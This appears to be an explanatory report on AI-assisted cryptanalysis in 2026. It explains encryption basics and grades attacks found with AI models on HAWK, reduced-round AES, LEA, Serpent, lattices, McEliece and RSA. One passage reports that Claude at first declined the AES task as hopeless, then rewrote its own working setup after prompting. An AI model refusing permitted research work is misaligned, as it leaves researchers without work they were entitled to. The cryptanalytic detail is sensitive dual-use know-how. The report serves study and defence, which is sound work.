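# Whether code-breaking by AI belongs among the serious risks of advanced AI

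## How encryption protects data and what it rests on

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is part of cryptography, which also provides ways to check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. Cryptography protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi networks. Paoletto (2026) adds cars and city power grids in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. All of this depends on a small set of basic algorithms called primitives, such as ciphers and signature schemes. Engineers use the same few primitives almost everywhere, so a weakness in one affects many systems at once. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat an algorithm by finding such weaknesses in its mathematics.

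### One visit to a website

When a browser opens an "https" address, it and the site's server run a protocol called TLS. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published the current text, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, in July 2026. The protocol is meant to provide a secure channel between two machines, even if they have never been in contact before and someone along the route is recording their traffic.

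The browser and server first agree on a secret, even though others can read the messages they exchange. The classic method is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which can be shown with small numbers. Both sides know the prime 23 and the base 5. The browser picks a secret exponent, 6, and sends the remainder when 5^6 is divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 15 and in the same way sends 19. The browser then raises 19 to the power 6, the server raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get the remainder 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but would need one of the exponents to get any further. Trial and error can find an exponent when the prime is this small, but nobody knows a practical way to do it when the prime is hundreds of digits long. Most connections now use a variant that replaces the remainders with points on an elliptic curve, because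 it gives the same strength with much shorter keys.

At this point the browser shares a secret with another computer but hasn't verified whose computer it is. The server therefore sends a certificate, in which a company that browser makers trust vouches that a particular public key belongs to this web address. It also sends a digital signature over the exchange so far, which only the holder of the matching private key can make but anyone with the public key can check. Key exchange and signatures together make up public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret or check a signature using a key that anyone may see.

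Both machines then turn their shared secret into keys for a symmetric cipher, in which sender and receiver use the same secret key. The cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), encrypts the page, the password and everything else in the visit. Public-key methods are too slow to encrypt that much data, so the machines use them only to set up the connection.

### What an attacker gains from each part

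An attacker who can break AES hardly needs to break anything else. They can directly decrypt recorded traffic, however the two sides agreed on the key, as well as encrypted disks and backups.

Defeating the key exchange has much the same effect on network traffic. The attacker computes the shared secret from the public values in a recording, derives the AES key and reads the conversation. TLS 1.3 normally uses fresh exponents for each new exchange, so the attacker must repeat the full work for each one unless part of it carries over. If one break costs millions of dollars, having to repeat it limits the damage considerably.

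An attacker who can forge signatures can pose as the bank or the mail server while a connection is being set up, and then read or change whatever passes through. Forgery doesn't decrypt old recordings, because the signing key plays no part in the shared secret. Signatures also guard remote logins and automatic software updates, and many signing keys stay in service for years, so an attacker can keep using one that took a lot of resources to break. The network company Cloudflare (2026) argues that "data leaks are severe, but broken authentication is catastrophic", because an intruder needs only one trusted key that somebody overlooked. The ranking depends on the attacker, though. Cloudflare acknowledges that someone able to break keys quickly might prefer only to read data, since reading leaves no trace, and it cites a comparison by Google's Sophie Schmieg with the breaking of Enigma in the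 Second World War.

### Bits of security

Cryptographers state the strength of a primitive in bits of security, the logarithm, base 2, of the work that the best known attack needs. For a good symmetric cipher the best known attack is close to trying every key. A 128-bit key is a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128 of them, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tests 10^18 keys a second would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds to go through them all. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, which makes the search roughly ten trillion years long. (On average the right key turns up halfway.)

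Each bit that an attack removes halves the search time. Removing ten of the 128 bits makes the search about a thousand times shorter, but it still takes ten billion years. Removing 64 bits cuts it to 18 seconds. News reports may describe both ciphers as "weakened", so the number of bits lost and the number left are far more informative than that word.

Key length alone doesn't determine how strong encryption is. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key gives about 128 bits of security, because the number of steps in the best known general attack is only about the square root of the number of possible keys. A 2,048-bit RSA key gives about 112 bits, because there are much faster ways to attack it than trying every possibility. These figures all assume the best attacks known today. A better algorithm would lower them as soon as someone found it, even if no device changed.

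### Problems with a hidden shortcut

A symmetric cipher has to be reversible for someone who holds the key, but its designer is otherwise fairly free to make it complicated. AES substitutes and mixes the data in repeated rounds, and a designer worried about an attack can add rounds or lengthen the key.

Public-key encryption gives designers much less freedom. The public key mathematically determines the private key, so the only obstacle for an attacker is the time it takes to work the private key out. Designers need a calculation that is easy to do but hard to undo, except for someone who knows a secret shortcut, which cryptographers call a trapdoor.

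RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, gets its trapdoor from prime numbers. For example, a key's owner might choose the primes 61 and 53 and publish their product, 3,233, together with the exponent 17. Anyone can then encrypt a number by raising it to the power 17 and keeping the remainder on division by 3,233. Raising the result to the power 2,753, and again keeping the remainder, recovers the original number. The owner can quickly calculate 2,753 from 61 and 53, but an outsider who has only the published numbers must first factor 3,233. Real keys use primes of three hundred digits or more.

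Few mathematical problems have turned out to be suitable for public-key cryptography, and nearly all the systems in use or close to use are based on the families of problems below.

| Problem | What the attacker must find | Schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring | The primes behind a published product | RSA |
| Discrete logarithms | The exponent behind a published remainder | Original Diffie–Hellman |
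| Elliptic curves | The number of steps between two points on a curve | X25519 and P-256 key exchange; ECDSA and EdDSA signatures |
| Lattices | A very short or very near point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions | ML-KEM key exchange; ML-DSA signatures |
| Codes | The deliberate errors in a message, without knowing the error-correcting code's hidden structure | McEliece encryption |

The lattice schemes in the table use structured lattices, which are grids with extra algebraic symmetry. The symmetry makes the schemes fast, but attackers may also be able to exploit it.

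Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption are hard. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that, for many public-key schemes, an efficient attack would yield an efficient solution to a particular mathematical problem, but how hard that problem is remains open. The belief that it has no practical solution is called a hardness assumption. RSA lacks even the full conditional proof, since nobody has shown that breaking it is as hard as factoring. An outright proof of hardness looks far off. Proving that factoring has no fast algorithm would also prove that P ≠ NP, which would settle the most famous open problem in computer science. Proving P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that factoring is hard, because factoring could still be easy.

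The evidence for these assumptions is therefore a record of failed attacks, and its weight depends on how many able people have tried and for how long. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) concludes that someone could discover an algorithm tomorrow that breaks every scheme built on one of these problems. Symmetric ciphers have no proof behind them either, but they have far more possible designs to fall back on. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo could so include, among the five possible worlds he described, one in which symmetric ciphers exist but public-key encryption does not.

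### The quantum threat

In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast algorithm for some of these problems, but it needs a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states called qubits. Such a machine could factor numbers and solve discrete logarithms efficiently, including on elliptic curves, and so would break the first three families in the table. Symmetric ciphers would suffer much less, because the best known general quantum search cuts the number of trials only to its square root, and a longer key makes up for that. Cloudflare wrote in April 2026 that no quantum computer able to break codes existed yet. It also reported an estimate from the quantum-computing group Oratomic that 10,000 qubits would be enough to break P-256, a number Cloudflare called shockingly low.

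A future break in encryption can still expose what people send today, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until they can read it. This practice is known as harvest now, decrypt later. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order from June, names it as a risk to American data. The US National Security Agency (NSA) went further in a December advisory, saying that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" (quoted in Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). A medical record or diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years is at risk from any break within that time, whether it comes from a quantum computer or from new mathematics.

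The planned defense against quantum computers is post-quantum cryptography, a set of public-key methods designed to resist them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose its standards through an open international competition that began in 2016. ML-KEM handles key exchange, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA handle signatures. SLH-DSA is an exception to the need for trapdoors, since it relies only on a scrambling function of the symmetric kind. "Post-quantum" means that nobody knows a practical quantum attack. An ordinary attack that nobody has thought of could still break these methods, so engineers combine them with older ones. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, specifies exchanges that use both an elliptic curve and ML-KEM and stay secure as long as either one is unbroken. The added data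 is modest. In the most common version, the browser sends 1,216 bytes instead of the 32 that the curve alone would take.

Replacing one algorithm with another across deployed systems is called migration, and it is at most half done. According to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026), post-quantum key exchange protected more than two-thirds of browser traffic to its network in June, while post-quantum signatures were barely past the pilot stage. The executive order it discusses gives US agencies until the end of 2030 to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key exchange, and until the end of 2031 for signatures. Even after a system adopts the new algorithm, an attacker may be able to force a connection back to the old one while the old one remains enabled. Cloudflare gives the example of SSLv3, a predecessor of TLS, which many servers kept enabled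 to support old browsers after the POODLE attack of 2014 exposed its weakness, and attackers exploited this.

### Three layers at which a system can fail

Even if its mathematics is sound, an encryption system can fail in its implementation, meaning the software and hardware that run the algorithm, or through the people who use it and look after its keys.

Implementation flaws can be subtle. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn about weak random number generators and about side channels, which are traces of a computation, such as its timing, that let an outsider work out a secret. If one bad generator supplies the secrets for both halves of a hybrid exchange, a leak through one half endangers the other. A mistake in a library can therefore defeat a design that would stay secure even if the mathematics behind either half were broken. More ordinary bugs, in code unrelated to cryptography, let an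 intruder into the machine where the data is already decrypted.

Attacks at the level of people and keys include stealing a private key from a badly guarded server, persuading an employee to reveal a password, and tricking a certificate company into vouching for the wrong person. Paoletto, citing IBM, attributes most data breaches to human error.

A vendor can patch a bug, and an owner can revoke a stolen key. But a flaw in an algorithm's mathematics affects every correct implementation of it. If larger keys cannot compensate for the flaw, the only remedy is to switch to a different algorithm, which Cloudflare expects to take years for signatures.

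AI is now at work on all three layers. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026), jointly with OpenAI, reported weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet, though none that affect NIST's post-quantum standards or immediately threaten the public. AI had got through the other two layers earlier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, from July, notes that its model Claude Mythos Preview could already find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In August more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Even Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who wants the field to put the migration first, grants that bugs which let an attacker run code on someone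 else's machine "might still matter more than cryptography". Given how much AI can already do through the software and the people around it, does AI that defeats the mathematics belong among the serious risks of advanced AI?

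## What counts as a break, and how AI results so far rank

Cryptographers call a scheme broken once someone finds an attack that takes less work than the scheme's designers promised, even if the attack is impractical to run. Most other people take "broken" to mean that an attacker can read the messages. Nearly everything AI has achieved in cryptanalysis since July 2026 falls between those two senses. Attacks can be sorted into five grades by how close they bring an attacker to someone's data.

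### Five grades of attack

An asymptotic result describes how the computation an attack needs grows with key length. The new attack beats earlier ones once keys are long enough, but that length may be far beyond any in use. Users have no reason to act on such a result, but standards bodies do, because longer keys may add less security than they had planned on and later researchers may make the attack effective at shorter key lengths.

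A theoretical attack applies to a specific cipher and key size. It takes fewer steps than trying every key, or than the best previous method, but still far more than anyone can carry out. Such attacks on full AES have existed for years, and the best save only about two bits compared with brute force, according to Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. A theoretical attack leaves recorded messages unreadable, but it shrinks the safety margin, which matters over time because attacks improve. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues described an attack on the SHA-1 hash function that needed about 2^69 steps, too many to run. In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch institute CWI carried out an improved version, when browsers had only just stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates.

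In a practical attack on a weakened version, someone has recovered a key on a real computer, but the cipher had some rounds removed or used a shorter key than recommended. Running the attack shows whether the idea is sound, which an estimate on paper cannot do. Users of the full version can carry on as before. The attack shows much less about that version, since each extra round or longer key can multiply the computation needed enormously.

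A practical attack on an unused scheme breaks it at its full proposed parameters before anyone relies on it. For example, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's first post-quantum competition, in an hour on a laptop. No user loses data, but the world loses a possible replacement, and people may trust schemes based on similar mathematics less.

Only a practical attack on deployed parameters exposes users directly. The severity depends on how much it costs to break each key, whether the attacker can read messages or only forge them, and how quickly the owners of affected systems can migrate.

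Each grade applies to one attack at one key size, so the same discovery can get different grades at different sizes. The grade doesn't measure how original the idea was or how much of it came from a machine. On the machine's contribution, Saarinen (2026) distinguishes two lines of work in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*. In the older one, researchers train a neural network on samples of plaintext and ciphertext and hope that it learns to recover keys, as Aron Gohr did in 2019 with a shortened version of the cipher Speck. In the newer one, which produced the 2026 results, large language models read the research literature, devise attacks and write the code to test them.

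### HAWK and the hidden symmetry

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for additional signature standards, where it was the only lattice-based scheme among nine candidates (The Hacker News, 2026). Its signatures take just 555 bytes, and it needs only whole-number arithmetic. On 28 July two Anthropic researchers, Straznickas and Weis (2026), published *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, which describes an attack found by Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model.

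A HAWK public key describes a lattice, or regular grid of points, in 2n dimensions, where n is 512 or 1,024 in the proposed versions. The lattice is the simplest one possible, the set of all points with whole-number coordinates, but the public key disguises it by describing it with skewed vectors and giving only their lengths and the angles between them. The private key holds the vectors' coordinates, and anyone who finds coordinates that match those lengths and angles can forge signatures. The usual attack looks for very short vectors in the lattice. The work required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so lowering the dimension greatly reduces it.

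One such trick was already partly known. An automorphism of a lattice is a symmetry, a motion that maps the grid onto itself, as a quarter turn does with graph paper. In 2025, van Gent and Pulles showed in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* that an attacker who knew a suitable automorphism could halve the dimension of the problem, and therefore the bits of security. A few symmetries are obvious from HAWK's algebra, but they don't help, and nobody knew how to find a useful one from the public key.

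Mythos found a way. The entries of a HAWK key are polynomials such as 3 + 5x + 2x² + 7x³, though with hundreds of terms. Replacing x with −x flips the sign of every odd term and gives 3 − 5x + 2x² − 7x³. Earlier attacks on schemes of this type had used a different operation, complex conjugation. The new attack uses the sign flip in three steps:

1. If B is the private key, written as a matrix, and τ(B) is its sign-flipped copy, then V = B⁻¹τ(B) measures how the two differ. The attacker cannot compute V directly, because it depends on B. But V must satisfy two sets of linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The whole-number solutions form a new lattice with n dimensions instead of 2n, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
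2. The new lattice is also close to a plain grid in disguise. A method that Léo Ducas published in 2023, suitably adapted, finds its shortest vectors by solving search problems in only n/2 + 1 dimensions.
3. V supplies the missing automorphism, and van Gent and Pulles's procedure turns that into a working private key.

The hardest search in the attack on HAWK-512 therefore takes place in 257 dimensions, rather than the about 452 that the designers had assumed. Straznickas and Weis prove this reduction without relying on unproven assumptions. They also ran the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for cryptanalysts. Their program recovered working private keys for two public keys, each within a few hours on a 96-core server.

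Anthropic puts the expected work for HAWK-256 at 2^64 before the attack and 2^38 after it, a factor of about 67 million. The technical paper starts from 2^62 under one model for estimating the work, which makes the factor 17 million. In the paper's count of logic gates, the core search falls from 2^74 to 2^52, a factor of four million. The factor depends on how the work is counted, and the recovered keys are stronger evidence than any of these figures.

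The attack remains theoretical at the sizes meant for real use, and nobody has reported attempting it. The proven bound lowers the number of gates needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108, and HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182. Anthropic concludes that the larger keys are still impractical to attack. Straznickas and Weis also give a less cautious estimate, in the style the designers used, of about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512. That would put the smaller proposed version close to what a very large organization could compute, although the estimate leaves out the work of moving data in and out of memory.

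The researcher who directed the work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Several Mythos agents shared the task, with access to published papers and mathematical software. Humans advised them mostly on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two of the agents examined the decisive idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other made it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for access to its models.

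Saarinen notes that the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's mathematical ingredients. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, likewise sees a much more thorough application of known tools, and finds that especially worrying because AI is so well suited to it. The HAWK team could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but compactness was the scheme's main attraction. They withdrew it the next morning, about 17 hours after publication according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), though Anthropic had already shared the attack with them in June.

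*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a second team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, independently found an attack on HAWK that took a different mathematical approach. Qtonic Quantum dates that team's draft to 17 July and describes its attack as weaker. Two models found separate attacks within weeks, which makes luck a less likely explanation and also suggests that HAWK had weaknesses anyone could have found by looking hard enough.

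Saarinen had already used AI to refute a human attack on the same scheme. In June, Cong Ling and three colleagues proposed a method that would have broken HAWK at every practical size if four plausible number-theoretic assumptions held. Saarinen spent 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a toy version with n = 8, the critical step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials, and with n = 16 it succeeded in none of 51. One of the assumptions was false, and the number of attempts needed grew far too fast. After the Anthropic paper, Ling told NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". That holds for this contest, but HAWK's designers introduced it only in 2022, and in May 2026 NIST was still asking for further study of the underlying problem.

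### Ciphers with rounds removed

Cryptanalysts have scrutinized AES for a quarter of a century. It scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes, and with a 128-bit key (AES-128) it repeats its scrambling step for ten rounds. Cryptanalysts routinely practice on versions with fewer rounds, and attacks on AES-128 have long stalled at seven. In the same July release, Anthropic improved the best 2013 attack on the seven-round version.

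The older attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker asks the key holder to encrypt blocks of the attacker's choosing, then guesses nine bytes of key material, enough to undo the outer rounds and expose four rounds in the middle. Four rounds of AES do not scramble data perfectly. If 256 inputs to these rounds differ only in their first byte, the first bytes of the outputs can form only a tiny fraction of all conceivable sequences. The attacker stores the possible sequences in a huge table beforehand and rejects any guess that produces a sequence not in the table.

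Mythos found a way to avoid guessing one of the nine bytes. AES substitutes bytes using a table called the S-box, which is equivalent to inverting the byte in a finite number system, then applying a simple linear rule and a shift. The model used this algebraic structure to devise a fingerprint for each sequence that stays the same whatever the value of that byte, a technique it named a Möbius bridge. This leaves the attacker with 256 times fewer guesses to try. At first, computing the fingerprint took so long that it cancelled the gain, but further techniques reduced the work for each table entry from about 2^19 lookups to 2^8.6. The whole attack went from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts them, making it 200 to 800 times faster.

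No one will use this attack, because it still needs 2^105 chosen blocks, all encrypted under the same key. At 16 bytes each, that is about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes. A device that encrypted a terabyte every second would need 20 trillion years to produce them, and its owner would have to cooperate throughout. The attack also works only on a weakened version of AES-128, with three fewer rounds than the real one. Green calls this theoretical result a small increment in knowledge. He also thinks the speed-up over the old attack is uncertain, because nobody can run either attack to compare them.

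Claude at first declined to look for a better attack, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for anything easy to remain. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, it rewrote its own working setup to search for new ideas. Over the next three days it received three substantive messages, all of them either encouraging it or demanding something worth publishing. The Möbius bridge appeared three days later. By the end the model had produced about a billion tokens, again for roughly $100,000. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) stresses that people picked the target and built the system in which the model worked.

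The two researchers, who are not cryptographers by training, spent several hundred hours learning enough of the field to check the claims. They had a computer verify a proof that wrong guesses seldom survive the test, and they ran the full attack on a miniature AES with four six-bit cells in place of sixteen bytes. Trying every key of this small cipher takes 2^24 steps, while the attack's table alone has 2^36 entries, so this run tested only whether the attack was correct.

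Specialists were close to the same idea. On 29 July, a day after Anthropic's announcement, the Cryptology ePrint Archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* by Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026). They exploit the same inversion inside the S-box and reduce both the time and memory needed for the same 2013 attack.

The attack on LEA is a much larger practical advance than the one on AES, though far fewer people had examined LEA. LEA is a cipher for small devices that has 24 rounds and is part of an international standard. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 steps, which made it impossible to carry out. Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, about 17 gigabytes, and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic could therefore test it by choosing random keys and recovering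 them. By July, the company had not worked out every detail. Some keys resist more than others, and it was still studying how far the method reaches into a fourteenth round. The attack does not threaten LEA's users, because the full cipher has eleven more rounds.

Anthropic also reported a practical key-recovery attack on Serpent, a cipher that competed with AES to become the standard, reduced to 6 of its 32 rounds. Earlier attacks on that version required more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts. Against the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, the model's improvements were less than tenfold.

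### Structured and unstructured lattices

ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, a signature standard derived from the Falcon scheme, all rely on structured lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems faster than anyone had thought possible. Otto (2026) says in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models helped find the algorithm.

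Outside reviewers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts, had two weeks to review the findings before publication. Their verdict appeared on the same day as CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

The size of a structured lattice of this kind depends on its degree n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial block, and its rank k, the number of blocks. CIRG gives the new algorithm's running time, apart from minor factors, as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, this becomes n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial. Written as a power of 2, this running time has an exponent that grows like the square of log n, far more slowly than in an exponential attack. Doubling n from 256 to 512 doubles the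 exponent of an attack that takes 2^n steps, but raises the exponent of one that takes n^(log n) steps only from 64 to 81, with logarithms to base 2.

The notation O(log n) hides a constant that multiplies the exponent, so ML-KEM, with n = 256, does not fall after 2^64 steps, as that arithmetic might suggest. A constant of 16 would turn 2^64 into 2^1,024. CIRG optimized the attack, with help from AI models, and estimated how many quantum operations it would need against ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions in the standards. It would need far more than 2^1,000, even on assumptions that favor the attacker. The reviewers call this scale "galactic". Older attacks would finish sooner, though they are also far out of reach.

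The way ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels also protects them. The speed-up appears as n increases, but both standards keep n at 256 and add blocks instead, which raises k. Because k is in the exponent of the new algorithm's running time, adding blocks makes the attack even slower. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organizations that already use these schemes to do nothing for now, since hastily changing keys or settings would be riskier.

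The result is therefore asymptotic, the lowest grade on the scale, and the attack also needs a large quantum computer. It still bothers cryptographers because designers had treated structured lattices as about as hard as generic ones, and the best practical attacks on these schemes ignore the algebraic structure. The new algorithm exploits that structure and shows that structured lattices are easier to attack than generic ones, at least at very large degrees. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices but still counted both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available. CIRG expects improved versions of the attack soon and leaves open whether any of them will make the schemes easier to break at the sizes in use.

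The panel's advice follows from that uncertainty. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than this attack requires. It also suggests choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and building systems that let engineers replace an algorithm quickly. It recommends that standards bodies approve more alternatives, even less efficient ones.

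Anthropic's other lattice papers support the opposite conclusion. The company found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra symmetry, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, structured or not. Some of its results also strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence for their post-quantum security. These theoretical results are stronger evidence than the failed searches, because a search that finds nothing is only as informative as the effort behind it. The panel therefore asks AI laboratories to disclose what they tried and for how long.

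CIRG's assessment also mentions, in a footnote, a separate group of attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. They draw on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that deciding whether any set of true-or-false values satisfies a long list of short conditions takes exponential time in the worst case. Computer scientists had assumed it in proving many results. The lattice attacks take "slightly subexponential" time, meaning that the exponent grows a little more slowly than the size of the problem. They also rank as asymptotic. An ordinary computer could in principle run them, so a large improvement to them would matter sooner than a large improvement to the quantum algorithm. But a slight asymptotic gain often disappears at real key sizes, where overheads dominate.

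### A half-century-old code-based scheme

McEliece encryption dates from 1978 and is regarded as the conservative choice among post-quantum methods. Its modern form, Classic McEliece, became part of an international standard in June 2026. Two months later, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues published *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*.

Their main result is a distinguisher, an algorithm that tells a McEliece public key from a random table of zeros and ones. It sets aside one column and finds the polynomials of a certain type that vanish, along with some of their derivatives, at all the other columns. It then checks whether they vanish at the missing column too, which they always do in a genuine key but often do not in a random table. Repeating the test with other columns makes the answer almost certain.

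The team estimates that the distinguisher, which tells Classic McEliece keys from random ones, takes between 2^114 and 2^124 operations, depending on the version. *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (Ivezic, 2026) compares this with the 2^151 to 2^287 operations needed to recover a message by the best general method. The comparison makes the new attack look stronger than it is, since recognizing a key is easier than reading a message, and the designers of Classic McEliece never promised that its keys would look random. The distinguisher also needs 13 to 380 exabytes of storage. It ranks as a theoretical attack, and it targets a property that users do not depend on.

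The same paper extends the test to decryption. The method tries to find the positions in an encrypted message that contain no deliberate errors, then uses linear algebra to recover the message from them. The researchers could not prove that it always rejects the positions with errors, but in partial experiments it rejected all of them in 1,769 of 1,800 trials. They did not run a full test because even the smallest suitable case would have required solving about 2^27 equations at once, and they described the attack as needing far more computing resources than is practical.

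Other researchers soon tried to go from recognizing keys to recovering them. Vedenev (2026), in *Extending Distinguishing to Key Recovery for Subfield Subcodes of GRS codes*, proposed a full key-recovery attack. Within days Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, reported experiments that contradict one of its assumptions. Saarinen (2026), in *Bit Operation Cost of "Holdout" Key-Recovery Attacks Against Classic McEliece*, then estimated that the attack, if it works, would take 2^127 bit operations for the smallest version and at most 2^145 for the others. All five figures are below the strength NIST's categories require. The memory needed also falls, to between roughly 350 terabytes and 77 petabytes, which large data centers have. The number of operations still protects the scheme, and there is real doubt about whether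 the method recovers keys at all.

AI played a supporting part in the August paper. According to the paper, people found the main idea by trial and error, after a failed attempt to build a system for querying databases privately. OpenAI's Codex then checked the results, made the attack more efficient, drafted some of the proofs and wrote code for the experiments. Ivezic points out that Codex helped most with the efficiency figures, which are also the figures other cryptographers are most likely to dispute.

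AI contributed more to a smaller McEliece result, an attack that runs on a laptop. Saarinen's experiments with language models led to HOVER, a variant of a known key-recovery attack. He tried it on puzzles that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had set for a prize contest. Each puzzle was labeled with the bits of work that a naive search would take. The hardest one solved by the time the contest closed in May 2024 was labeled 83. HOVER solved one labeled 252 in just over six minutes. The attack depends on special settings that those puzzles have and Classic McEliece avoids, so it is practical only against a weakened version.

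Few people use Classic McEliece so far. The VPN company Mullvad has included it by default in its desktop software since January 2025, but only in a hybrid with ML-KEM.

### RSA at the old key sizes

The remaining results concern RSA keys shorter than today's standard of 2,048 bits. Certificate companies stopped issuing 1,024-bit keys for public websites more than a decade ago, but older equipment and some email systems still use them.

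The record for factoring a number from the RSA company's public challenge reached 829 bits in 2020 and stood for more than six years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, published by PostQuantum.com, reports that it was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the firm's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis, one of the two researchers behind the HAWK paper, reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted open-source factoring programs to run on graphics processors and used idle machines, but neither result involved new mathematics.

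These are practical attacks on a weakened version, since hardly anyone uses 896-bit keys. The RSA problem lost no bits of security, but a large factoring job now takes less expert labor and special equipment. Weis argues that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with data centers full of graphics processors. The standard formula for the best factoring method supports this, since a rough calculation puts the work for a 1,024-bit key at about 30 times that for an 896-bit key. A 2,048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much work as an 896-bit key, so the same approach offers no way to break it.

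Digg reported in November 2026, in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, that the company's AI agents had found both weaknesses within weeks, guided by human experts. One lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring many keys in bulk, which can make a large shared computation affordable by spreading its cost over enough victims. Of all the published results, these come nearest to systems in use. If an attacker can afford to run the attacks, they rank as practical attacks on deployed, though outdated, parameters. Otherwise they are theoretical. Either way, the remedy is to retire keys that have been too short for years.

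### The results side by side

No published AI result gives an attacker a practical way to read or forge anything at a key size that standards bodies still recommend. The table leaves out the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December but did not publish, because outsiders can't grade them.

| Result | Grade | Classical or quantum | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA | Deployed but outdated parameters if affordable to run, otherwise theoretical | Classical | Old systems that still use such keys |
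| HAWK signatures | Practical on the weakened HAWK-256, theoretical at proposed sizes | Classical | None; designers withdrew the scheme |
| RSA numbers of 862 and 896 bits | Practical on a weakened version, by a known method | Classical | None directly; 1,024-bit keys are the next target |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | Practical on a weakened version | Classical | None |
| Serpent, 6 of 32 rounds | Practical on a weakened version | Classical | None |
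| HOVER attack on McEliece puzzles | Practical on a weakened version | Classical | None |
| Classic McEliece distinguisher and its extensions | Theoretical; key recovery disputed | Classical | Some VPN software, with no practical effect |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Theoretical, on a weakened version | Classical | None |
| Attacks using the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis | Asymptotic | Classical | Structured-lattice schemes, in theory only |
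| Quasi-polynomial lattice algorithm | Asymptotic | Quantum | ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, in theory only |

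## Weaknesses announced but not published

Governments have reacted most strongly to findings that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic and OpenAI announced them in a five-paragraph joint statement on 5 December 2026. The companies said that researchers at each company, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, not in any implementation, and have always existed. The companies did not name any algorithm or key size, or estimate how much work an attack would take. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

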